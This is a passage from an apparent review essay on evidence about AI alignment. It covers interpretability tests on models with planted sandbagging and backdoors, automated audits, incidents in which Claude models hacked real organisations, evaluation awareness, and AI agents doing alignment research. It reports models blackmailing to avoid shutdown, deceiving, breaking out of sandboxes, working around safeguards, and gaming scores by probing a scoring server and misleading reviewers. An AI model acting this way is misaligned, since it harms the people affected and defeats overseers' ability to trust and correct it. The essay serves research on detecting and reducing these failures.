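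The blue team could not reliably tell the two kinds of model apart. The sandbaggers imitated a weaker model well enough to defeat tests based on outputs. Probes were more promising, but the red team could train in behaviour that made their results misleading. Additional training worked better, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance. The training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement did not prove sandbagging.

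Researchers have since tried newer tools on models with planted flaws. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates how the activity at one token and one layer would change the model's chance of saying each word, then or later. Averaging over a thousand prompts separates a general tendency to say a word from effects specific to one sentence. The output is a ranked list of words, which included "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for a model trained to write malicious code.

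The lens doesn't need a labelled example of the flaw, so it could show an auditor a motive that nobody had thought to look for. However, it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output from the first third of the network is mostly noise. When the researchers suppressed the activity that the lens reads, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex internal reasoning. If scheming requires such reasoning, the lens should reveal some of it. But this experiment was on today's models, and a more capable one might do complex reasoning in some other way.

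*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original version. The differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which appear only in response to a trigger. Companies have earlier versions of their own models, so they could do the same. The comparison reveals only what changed, so it would miss a flaw that both versions had.

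### Where simpler methods did better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that weren't in the training examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025 that the autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes, which were nearly perfect. A classifier using about 20 autoencoder features could fit the training examples but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts. An autoencoder trained specifically on chat data closed only about half the gap with ordinary probes.

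Across more than 100 datasets, classifiers built on autoencoder features also did worse on average than logistic regression, the simple formula behind the probe above, applied directly to the activations. They did worse even when labelled examples were scarce or some labels were wrong, where readable features might have helped. Researchers have also trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found that common measures of feature quality often fail to distinguish the resulting features from those of trained networks. A feature with a sensible label may therefore reflect the text more than anything the model has learned to compute.

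Some researchers object that these comparisons are a poor test. Probes are also a form of interpretability, and tasks with labelled examples favour them, while an autoencoder should be most useful when nobody has labelled the problem. This is a fair point, but the results are still a problem for autoencoders. If a handful of features captured how a model represents harmful intent, a classifier using them should have done nearly as well as the probe.

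### Whether to aim for complete understanding

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind explained why it had largely given up on reverse-engineering whole models. The team recommends choosing problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well, and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. Finding the objective in Marks and colleagues' model would be one such task. The team also advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and to invent something new only if those fail.

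The setbacks with autoencoders are the best argument for this programme. Researchers spent years improving a tool before finding that one needing far fewer resources worked better for a task they cared about. Nanda also no longer thinks that safety requires a complete understanding of a model. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help people get by, if other methods fill the gaps.

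*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should keep aiming for full understanding, because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is going on. It cites progress in finding simpler circuits that faithfully describe a network's behaviour. If two models passed every test, one because it was honest and the other because it recognised tests, a method that predicts behaviour on the tests would not distinguish them, but an explanation of how each model decides what to do would.

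Critics also doubt that researchers can plan for the most important discoveries. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a reader imagines Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the more practical objection that reading a model's internals takes extra effort, which methods that never look inside the model avoid. If both kinds of method compete for the best score, only the interpretability work that raises the score will survive, whether or not it explains anything.

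The pragmatic programme seems right for problems that already exist, because researchers can test whether a tool helps. Its weakness is that proxy tasks normally have known answers, while the hard part of alignment involves problems whose answers nobody knows. The ambitious programme could go further, but nobody has yet reverse-engineered a large language model, and its supporters can't say how long that would take.

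Anthropic's team has also become more pragmatic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team used to focus mainly on a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so the team wants to monitor their activations directly. Lindsey also wants to know why models have misbehaved in real incidents. The explanation often depends on what they were "thinking" when they acted.

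### A second look at neurons

While these teams were lowering their ambitions, other researchers began to argue that fully understanding a model is easier than it had seemed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped produce.

Researchers who first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata trained versions with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. With less room, the neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated concepts.

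The essay makes a similar claim about language models. In 2023 OpenAI researchers using an automated method could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons, by their most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

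*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, adds controlled tests on a different Qwen model. For each token, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the parts of the network that the token used, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Predicting the neuron's activity token by token was harder. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted simulated activations, they reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage.

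Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible conclusion at Anthropic by studying what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in an open Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also confirmed that facts are spread over many neurons, although those neurons usually represent concepts related to the fact.

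In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a model's computations about as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. If that holds up, researchers can trace circuits in the model itself without first building an imperfect copy, which was one of the main weaknesses of the 2025 graphs. But Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons on every measure they used, so the choice of unit isn't settled.

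Even if individual neurons were readable, there would be a great many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Goodfire's test kept 320 neurons in the selected parts of each layer of the Qwen model. At that rate, a model with 40 layers would use 12,800 neurons per token, and a 200-token answer would involve about 2.5 million activations.

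Only AI agents could read that much, and someone would have to check their work. The first stage, checking the descriptions of individual neurons, is a crisp task because each description either predicts the neuron's activity or doesn't. Deciding whether thousands of well-described neurons together represent a dangerous plan is a fuzzy task, so the agents would need the kind of supervision that scalable oversight is meant to provide.

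Descriptions also depend on the text researchers use to test them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that the field was originally meant partly to anticipate problems nobody had yet seen in use, including in future models. A description can be accurate for ordinary text but wrong for the rare situation in which a model could cause a disaster, and Goodfire's tests don't rule this out.

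### What would be enough

How good these tools need to be depends on the job. The easiest job is catching a flaw that researchers have already seen, because they can train a probe on examples. Suppose a probe catches 99 per cent of deceptive outputs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones, and one output in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million outputs, it would catch 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and also flag 9,999 honest ones, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. That could still be useful, since reviewers would have about 10,000 outputs to examine instead of a million, but they would need to be able to tell which of those were deceptive without relying on the probe.

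Finding a flaw that nobody has seen is harder. Three teams found one in Marks and colleagues' game, with access to the data that had created it. The sandbagging game suggests that success is much less likely when someone designs the flaw to avoid detection. We don't yet know whether an accidental flaw would be easier or harder to find than a planted one. No person would have hidden it on purpose, but a scheming model might hide it, and auditors wouldn't know there was anything to find.

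Showing that a model has no serious flaw is the hardest job, and the one a safety case for superintelligence would most need. Suppose a tool meets Nanda's standard by picking up 90 per cent of concepts 90 per cent of the time, so it has a 19 per cent chance of missing any given appearance of a dangerous concept. If the misses are independent, a concept that appears five times has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of escaping every time. But if a tenth of the model's concepts are always invisible to the tool, the chance of missing a dangerous one never falls below about 10 per cent, however long the auditors watch. Training a model until the tool stops raising alarms could make this worse, by favouring versions whose dangerous concepts the tool can't detect.

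A more accurate reconstruction could still miss rare mechanisms. Transcoders learn to minimise their average error, and a mechanism that operates on one prompt in a million contributes almost nothing to that average. Researchers could reduce the unexplained share from 21.7 per cent to 0.1 per cent and still leave out the circuit that matters. To rule out such a circuit, they would need a limit on what the unexplained part of the network could do on any input, including untested ones.

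## What released and pre-release models show

Nobody can yet rule out a serious flaw by examining a model's internals, so AI companies judge a new model mainly by how it behaves. Behavioral evidence has an advantage over theorems and controlled experiments because it comes from the systems people use or are about to use.

### How developers audit a model

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes automated auditing as Anthropic's best overall measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one. An AI auditing agent is given a scenario, acts it out with the model under test, and tries to get that model to misbehave. A separate judge model then scores the transcript. In one scenario, the model under test is a shopping assistant on the dark web. In another, it will soon be shut down unless people come to harm.

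*Automated Behavioral Audit* summarizes Anthropic's method in April 2026. Staff write about 1,150 scenarios, and the agent runs 2,300 sessions with each model. It sets the model's instructions, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the model tries to use. It can also write the start of the model's reply, to see whether the model continues in the same direction, or rewind the conversation and try something else. The judge scores the model on roughly 30 dimensions, including honesty and anything that might make the evaluation unreliable.

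Researchers have tested auditing agents on models with planted flaws. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an early agent that uncovered 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that pre-release audits at the company can catch a model trained to sabotage it openly, though a model that tried to hide the sabotage would be a harder test.

Besides auditing its models, Anthropic reviews records of training and internal use, runs narrower tests of particular behaviours and examines its models' internal activity. OpenAI similarly combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and auditing agents, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

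One weakness of Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.8 is that both the investigator and the judge were also Claude models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading of the company's report on the model, warns that their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If Claude models tend to accept a certain kind of misleading answer, a Claude judge may not mark it down. Outside testers ran similar scenarios, but fewer of them.

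### The improvement during 2025

Some theories of misalignment predict that heavy reinforcement learning will produce models that pursue their own goals and deceive people to achieve them. The first models trained this way gave that prediction some support. Leike recalls that OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, its successor o3 lied a lot, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests. Most of these early models would blackmail people in staged scenarios to avoid being discontinued. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 had the highest deception rates yet, which made Leike nervous enough to write an internal memo. Anthropic fixed most of this before release.

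Later models scored better. In Anthropic's audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models the company had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved, and GPT-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.5. Fixed tests and users' impressions also suggested that models had improved.

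Leike credits simple interventions with reducing how often models blackmail people or otherwise act against them in agentic tasks. The team wrote some examples for supervised training, added some reinforcement learning prompts, and made artificial data for the reward model. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of this behaviour in tests was essentially zero.

This is evidence against the view that more reinforcement learning inevitably makes models more deceptive, but weaker evidence about why the models improved. Anthropic trained them on situations like those in its tests, so they may have learned a general lesson about how to treat people, or only what to do in stories of that kind. The improvement on other measures suggests that at least some of what they learned was general. Leike also points out that it would be pretty easy to make an equally capable but malicious Claude, so whoever controls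 the training can easily undo the good behaviour.

### Incidents the audits did not predict

In 2026, Anthropic began releasing its most capable models in two forms, Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

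In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the first of these pairs, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, rated Mythos 5 about as well aligned as Opus 4.8. Seven weeks later, the company disclosed that Claude models, including Mythos 5, had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that had been left connected to the internet by mistake. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed a break-in by its own models days earlier.

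Anthropic later found a fourth incident and studied the first three in depth. It had initially thought the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, as their written reasoning repeatedly stated. It now thinks this explanation was too generous. Mythos 5 had considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran the model with edits that made this clearer, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also examined its internal activity, but found only weak signs that the model was sometimes less sure than it claimed.

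Anthropic describes the problems as recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It found no sign that any of them had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight, so the failure was serious but not scheming. Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its intended scope.

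By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and the model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

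These counts can't be converted into a rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use. Nine runs out of 43 is 21 per cent, but that rate applies only to one model in one unusual test. The counts also depend on where a company looks. Anthropic found its first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed the fourth because the company had not yet identified all the tests with internet access. After finding it, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed, finding no other cases as severe. Other companies may have searched more or less thoroughly, so 19 cases at one company and four at another don't show that the second has better-aligned models.

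### What happened after the incidents

Later models did better on tests based on these failures. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In November, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

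A twelvefold drop in five months is impressive, and it fits the optimists' argument that developers learn from failures. But by then Anthropic knew what to test for. It says that it has added tests for these behaviours and that other gaps in its testing probably remain. The November result is good evidence that a company can reduce a failure it has already seen, but much weaker evidence about whether the next audit will reveal a new one.

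Progress has also been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports slightly more misaligned behaviour in audits than Opus 5 showed, though less than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when its instructions asked for this and the harm seemed low. During internal use, it worked around safeguards to complete a user's task in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. That rate would still allow up to a thousand cases in ten million completions.

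Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of such reports, tentatively agrees that the risk from the newest model is low. But Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that these ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes", because the company collects a lot of data and then makes a judgement call, with no stated rule linking the two.

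### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, makes good scores harder to interpret because the model may behave differently in real use. OpenAI reports that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. When AISI asked Opus 4.8 to distinguish evaluations from real use, it was right 79 per cent of the time, up from 68 per cent for Opus 4.7. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

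A model might suspect a test every time and still behave as it would otherwise, which is what Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to do, so the 96 per cent figure doesn't mean that the same share of this model's good behaviour was an act. How far we can trust a score depends on how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

Researchers can estimate this by finding patterns of internal activity that go with treating a situation as a test, suppressing them, and running the same scenarios again. Because suppressing any activity can disturb a model, they also suppress a pattern that should have nothing to do with tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of sessions normally, 4 per cent with the unrelated pattern suppressed, and 5 per cent with the test-related patterns suppressed. Researchers can then attribute only one percentage point of the three-point increase to awareness.

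Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes tests of this kind from 2025. Leike's best guess from that year's evidence was that awareness of being tested had a fairly small effect on Anthropic's models compared with the progress they had made. In the best example, Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that one training dataset was causing a lot of the awareness and removed it. The finished model suspected tests much less and also misbehaved much less. If awareness had been the main reason for the good scores, removing some of it should have made them worse. This is a reasonable argument, although other parts of the training may have changed too, and Leike did not extend the conclusion to other companies' models.

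The results for Opus 4.8 in 2026 were less clear. With the test-related patterns suppressed, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse, deceived people somewhat more without prompting, and left out important information more often. Anthropic interpreted this as a sign that awareness of being tested made the model modestly more honest and thorough. But one of the supposedly meaningless patterns reduced the model's remarks about being tested roughly as much as the real ones did, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from removing awareness and how much from disturbing the model.

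Anthropic also has an AI investigator with interpretability tools review audit transcripts for signs of awareness. A judge gives each transcript a score from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the internal signals connect the suspicion to a specific choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports how many transcripts reached that level:

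| Model | Transcripts in which awareness appeared to shape a choice |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures are not comparable with AISI's 96 per cent, which counts how often the possibility of an evaluation came up at all. They are also not comparable with the 29 per cent that *Evaluation Awareness* gives for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, which is the share of transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test. cheema's main objection is that Anthropic published little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The objection seems right, because a reader who learns that awareness affected a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts can't tell whether the model would otherwise have behaved worse, better or just differently.

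A model may behave worse when it suspects a test, although people usually worry that it will behave better. In the cybersecurity incidents, Claude models repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation while they were doing harm. In Anthropic's later replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. Some bad scores may therefore exaggerate how badly a model would behave in a situation it knew to be real. But a model that treats reality as a test is also dangerous, and auditors who assume that suspecting a test always improves behaviour would miss this.

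More realistic tests would help. Anthropic has added realism measures to Petri, its auditing tool, and AIAIAI.FYI recommends realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. Realism becomes harder to achieve as models get better at spotting inconsistencies. It is hardest for the situations that matter most, such as an opportunity to escape human control, because developers can't safely provide a real one and a very capable model may recognise a fake. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

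Developers can also monitor models in real use, where there is no test for them to detect. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### Better behaviour and higher stakes

Even if the scores are accurate, the improvement may be too slow. The essay *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) argues that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Models still lie, exploit flaws in their training tasks and give in to adversarial prompts, and they are far from reliable enough for high-stakes uses. If each year models misbehaved half as often but companies gave them four times as much consequential work, harmful actions would double annually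 even as alignment scores improved.

The essay's graphs are sketches of its author's intuitions, as the title indicates, so they don't establish how fast either line is rising. The incidents give the argument some support. Mythos 5 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 before release, but in the wrong environment its recklessness had consequences that Anthropic had not seen in earlier models.

The same essay also claims, more hopefully, that alignment has continued to improve even though AI has arguably passed the point where people could supervise it reliably at scale. Developers use models to monitor other models, which works because the models have shown no very significant scheming or collusion. This is compatible with Leike's view that people can still read and understand what models produce, since a specialist could probably understand almost any one of 481 million transcripts, though nobody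 could read them all. So far, AI supervisors have mostly solved the problem of there being too much output for people to read. A superintelligence would also produce output that people couldn't understand, and no released model has yet tested whether AI supervisors can solve that problem.

Observation also cannot rule out rare behaviour. If a behaviour never appears in 2,300 independent sessions, we can be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than about 0.13 per cent of such sessions (3 ÷ 2,300). That still allows up to about 1,300 cases in a million conversations. More sessions would lower this limit, but it would apply only to situations like those in the audit, so it would not cover a model that misbehaves only when there are clear signs that it is not being tested.

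The evidence against widespread scheming is therefore more convincing for current models than it would be for much more capable ones. Investigators can usually reconstruct how today's models cheated or overreached, and Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found no long-term strategic deception. A more capable schemer would try to keep monitoring from finding any. The March essay warns that if models that already understand their situation this well started scheming, developers would struggle even to measure their alignment, let alone improve it.

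## Trials of AI doing alignment research

Many researchers hope to align an AI that is about as good at alignment research as they are, while they can still follow its work. They would then have it work out how to align its successors. Much of the optimism at AI companies depends on this plan.

OpenAI adopted an early version of the idea of using AI to do alignment research. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a team at the company, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to start by building a trustworthy AI researcher with human-level ability. Leike has since moved to Anthropic and still defends the idea.

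### The bootstrapping argument

Leike's current version, in *Alignment is not solved*, goes roughly as follows:

1. Aligning a superintelligence directly may be extremely difficult, because it would be so much smarter than people.
2. People don't have to do it themselves. They need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and aligned enough to be trusted with it.
3. They can check such a model's work, because alignment research is their own field.
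4. If people could work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI as good as they are could work it out too.
5. Current models are already close to this level and the remaining steps look small, so developers can adjust their safeguards as they go.

The evidence for the last step is how much of Anthropic's alignment research Claude took over during 2025. At the start of the year, people wrote most of the research code by hand, and by the end Claude wrote almost all of it. Claude also ran standard experiments mostly by itself and did most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll late that year, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

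The fourth step does not address speed. If the work would take people fifty years, one AI of the same ability working at the same pace would also need fifty years. The plan therefore relies on many copies working much faster than people. This makes it harder for people to read everything, which weakens the third step.

Alignment research is also largely fuzzy, and Anthropic has made little progress on fuzzy tasks. Leike argues that researchers can turn much of it into crisp tasks. They can already measure progress on weak-to-strong generalization, and automated audits score released models. For other tasks, they could write a scoring guide, let AI optimise against it, and revise it whenever the AI found a loophole. If models are bad at choosing research directions, the models could try a great many, and people could select the interesting results for them to replicate.

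### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial of this approach, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike. The researchers had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. They scored each method by its performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 means the strong model did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

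The teacher and student were small open models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, respectively. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem. Each had its own sandbox, and they shared code and posted findings on a forum. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a remote server, which returned the PGR. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they had reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

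One of their methods, which scored 0.78, starts by getting the student's own opinion about each pair of answers before any training, using several wordings and both orders. It then estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of examples and combines the two opinions using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives answer A a 70 per cent chance of being better, but the teacher picks B and is right 60 per cent of the time on examples like this. The chance that A is better is then

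0.7 × 0.4 ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

so the method overrules the teacher. The student trains on the revised labels, and the process repeats with its improved opinions.

The researchers could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. That supports Leike's third step, at least for research at this level. The comparison with people is weaker evidence, because the two researchers only tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. Unlimited submissions also let the agents choose methods that did well on the test data by chance.

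Results on tasks the agents had not been working on are a better sign of how well the methods work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the trial, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. Another top method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code.

The method based on Bayes' rule did not help a production model. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's initial probabilities for the company's data were too close to 50 per cent to correct many labels. In the example above, if the student had given A only a 52 per cent chance, the formula would give 42 per cent and the method would keep the teacher's label. The researchers suspect that a better way of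 asking the model would have produced stronger probabilities. Anthropic calls the method it tested the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that scored 0.78, so the result may not apply to the method that scored 0.97.

The agents also gamed the score in ways the researchers had not predicted. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction and seeing whether the PGR rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

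Anthropic deliberately chose a problem for the trial that was unusually easy to automate because it had a single objective score. The company doesn't claim the trial shows that Claude is a general-purpose alignment scientist.

### Ten known failures

In a second trial, which Anthropic released in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested AI agents on ten faults that developers already try to remove from their models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). The faults included deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small open model to reduce it. Each method trained the model for about half an hour on one chip.

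The design closed several of April's loopholes. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and they never saw the test questions. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and another instance of Claude checked their code before it ran. A method failed if it significantly reduced the model's general abilities. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, so it could not make up the explanation after seeing the result.

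A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 81 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 4 per cent on another gets √(0.81 × 0.04) = 0.18, although the ordinary average is about 0.43. If a method makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its combined score is zero.

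Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted in simulated conversations in Petri, the company's auditing tool. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

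Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, up to eight hours each to propose methods. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, which is a severe handicap when a single benchmark that doesn't improve reduces the score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so part of it was luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison and note that researchers at leading companies might have done better.

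In Anthropic's figures for deception, the size of Claude's lead over people depends heavily on the comparison used. Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap and people closed 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average over six proposals. Claude's best method was about 20 per cent better than the best human one.

Human ideas did not help the agents either. The 30 runs in which agents started from a researcher's proposal had similar results to another 30 in which they chose their own direction. This suggests that guidance from experienced people adds little once somebody has chosen the benchmarks, at least for failures that already have a large literature.

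Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, eight involved misleading the reviewer, and some runs fell into more than one group. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for the failure it targeted. The true rate could be higher, though Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating because the agents tended to reveal it in their written reasoning. It warns that future models may not.

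The experiment closest to the bootstrapping plan used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had some initial safety training but had not gone through most of Anthropic's usual process. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples.

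A weaker model can therefore do useful alignment work on a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score, which covered only those ten failures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also expect progress to slow when failures appear only after a model has worked for days. If each attempt took three days to test, five agents would need about three months for 150 attempts.

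### Choosing what to work on

In both trials, people chose the problem and the measure of success. Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models design and interpret experiments once they are given a problem. The model planned experiments for eight AI research tasks, and a separate agent wrote and ran the code so that programming skill would matter less. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each task was the baseline. The researchers compared how much computing time the experiments needed. If the expert's experiments took 40 hours on a chip to reach a result and the model's took 20, the model had a multiplier of 2.

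The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, every 14.6 months, so the recent acceleration is mostly in how quickly models reach expert-level results.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no component new to the research literature. They found none in the human submissions either, so this may reflect the tasks more than the models.

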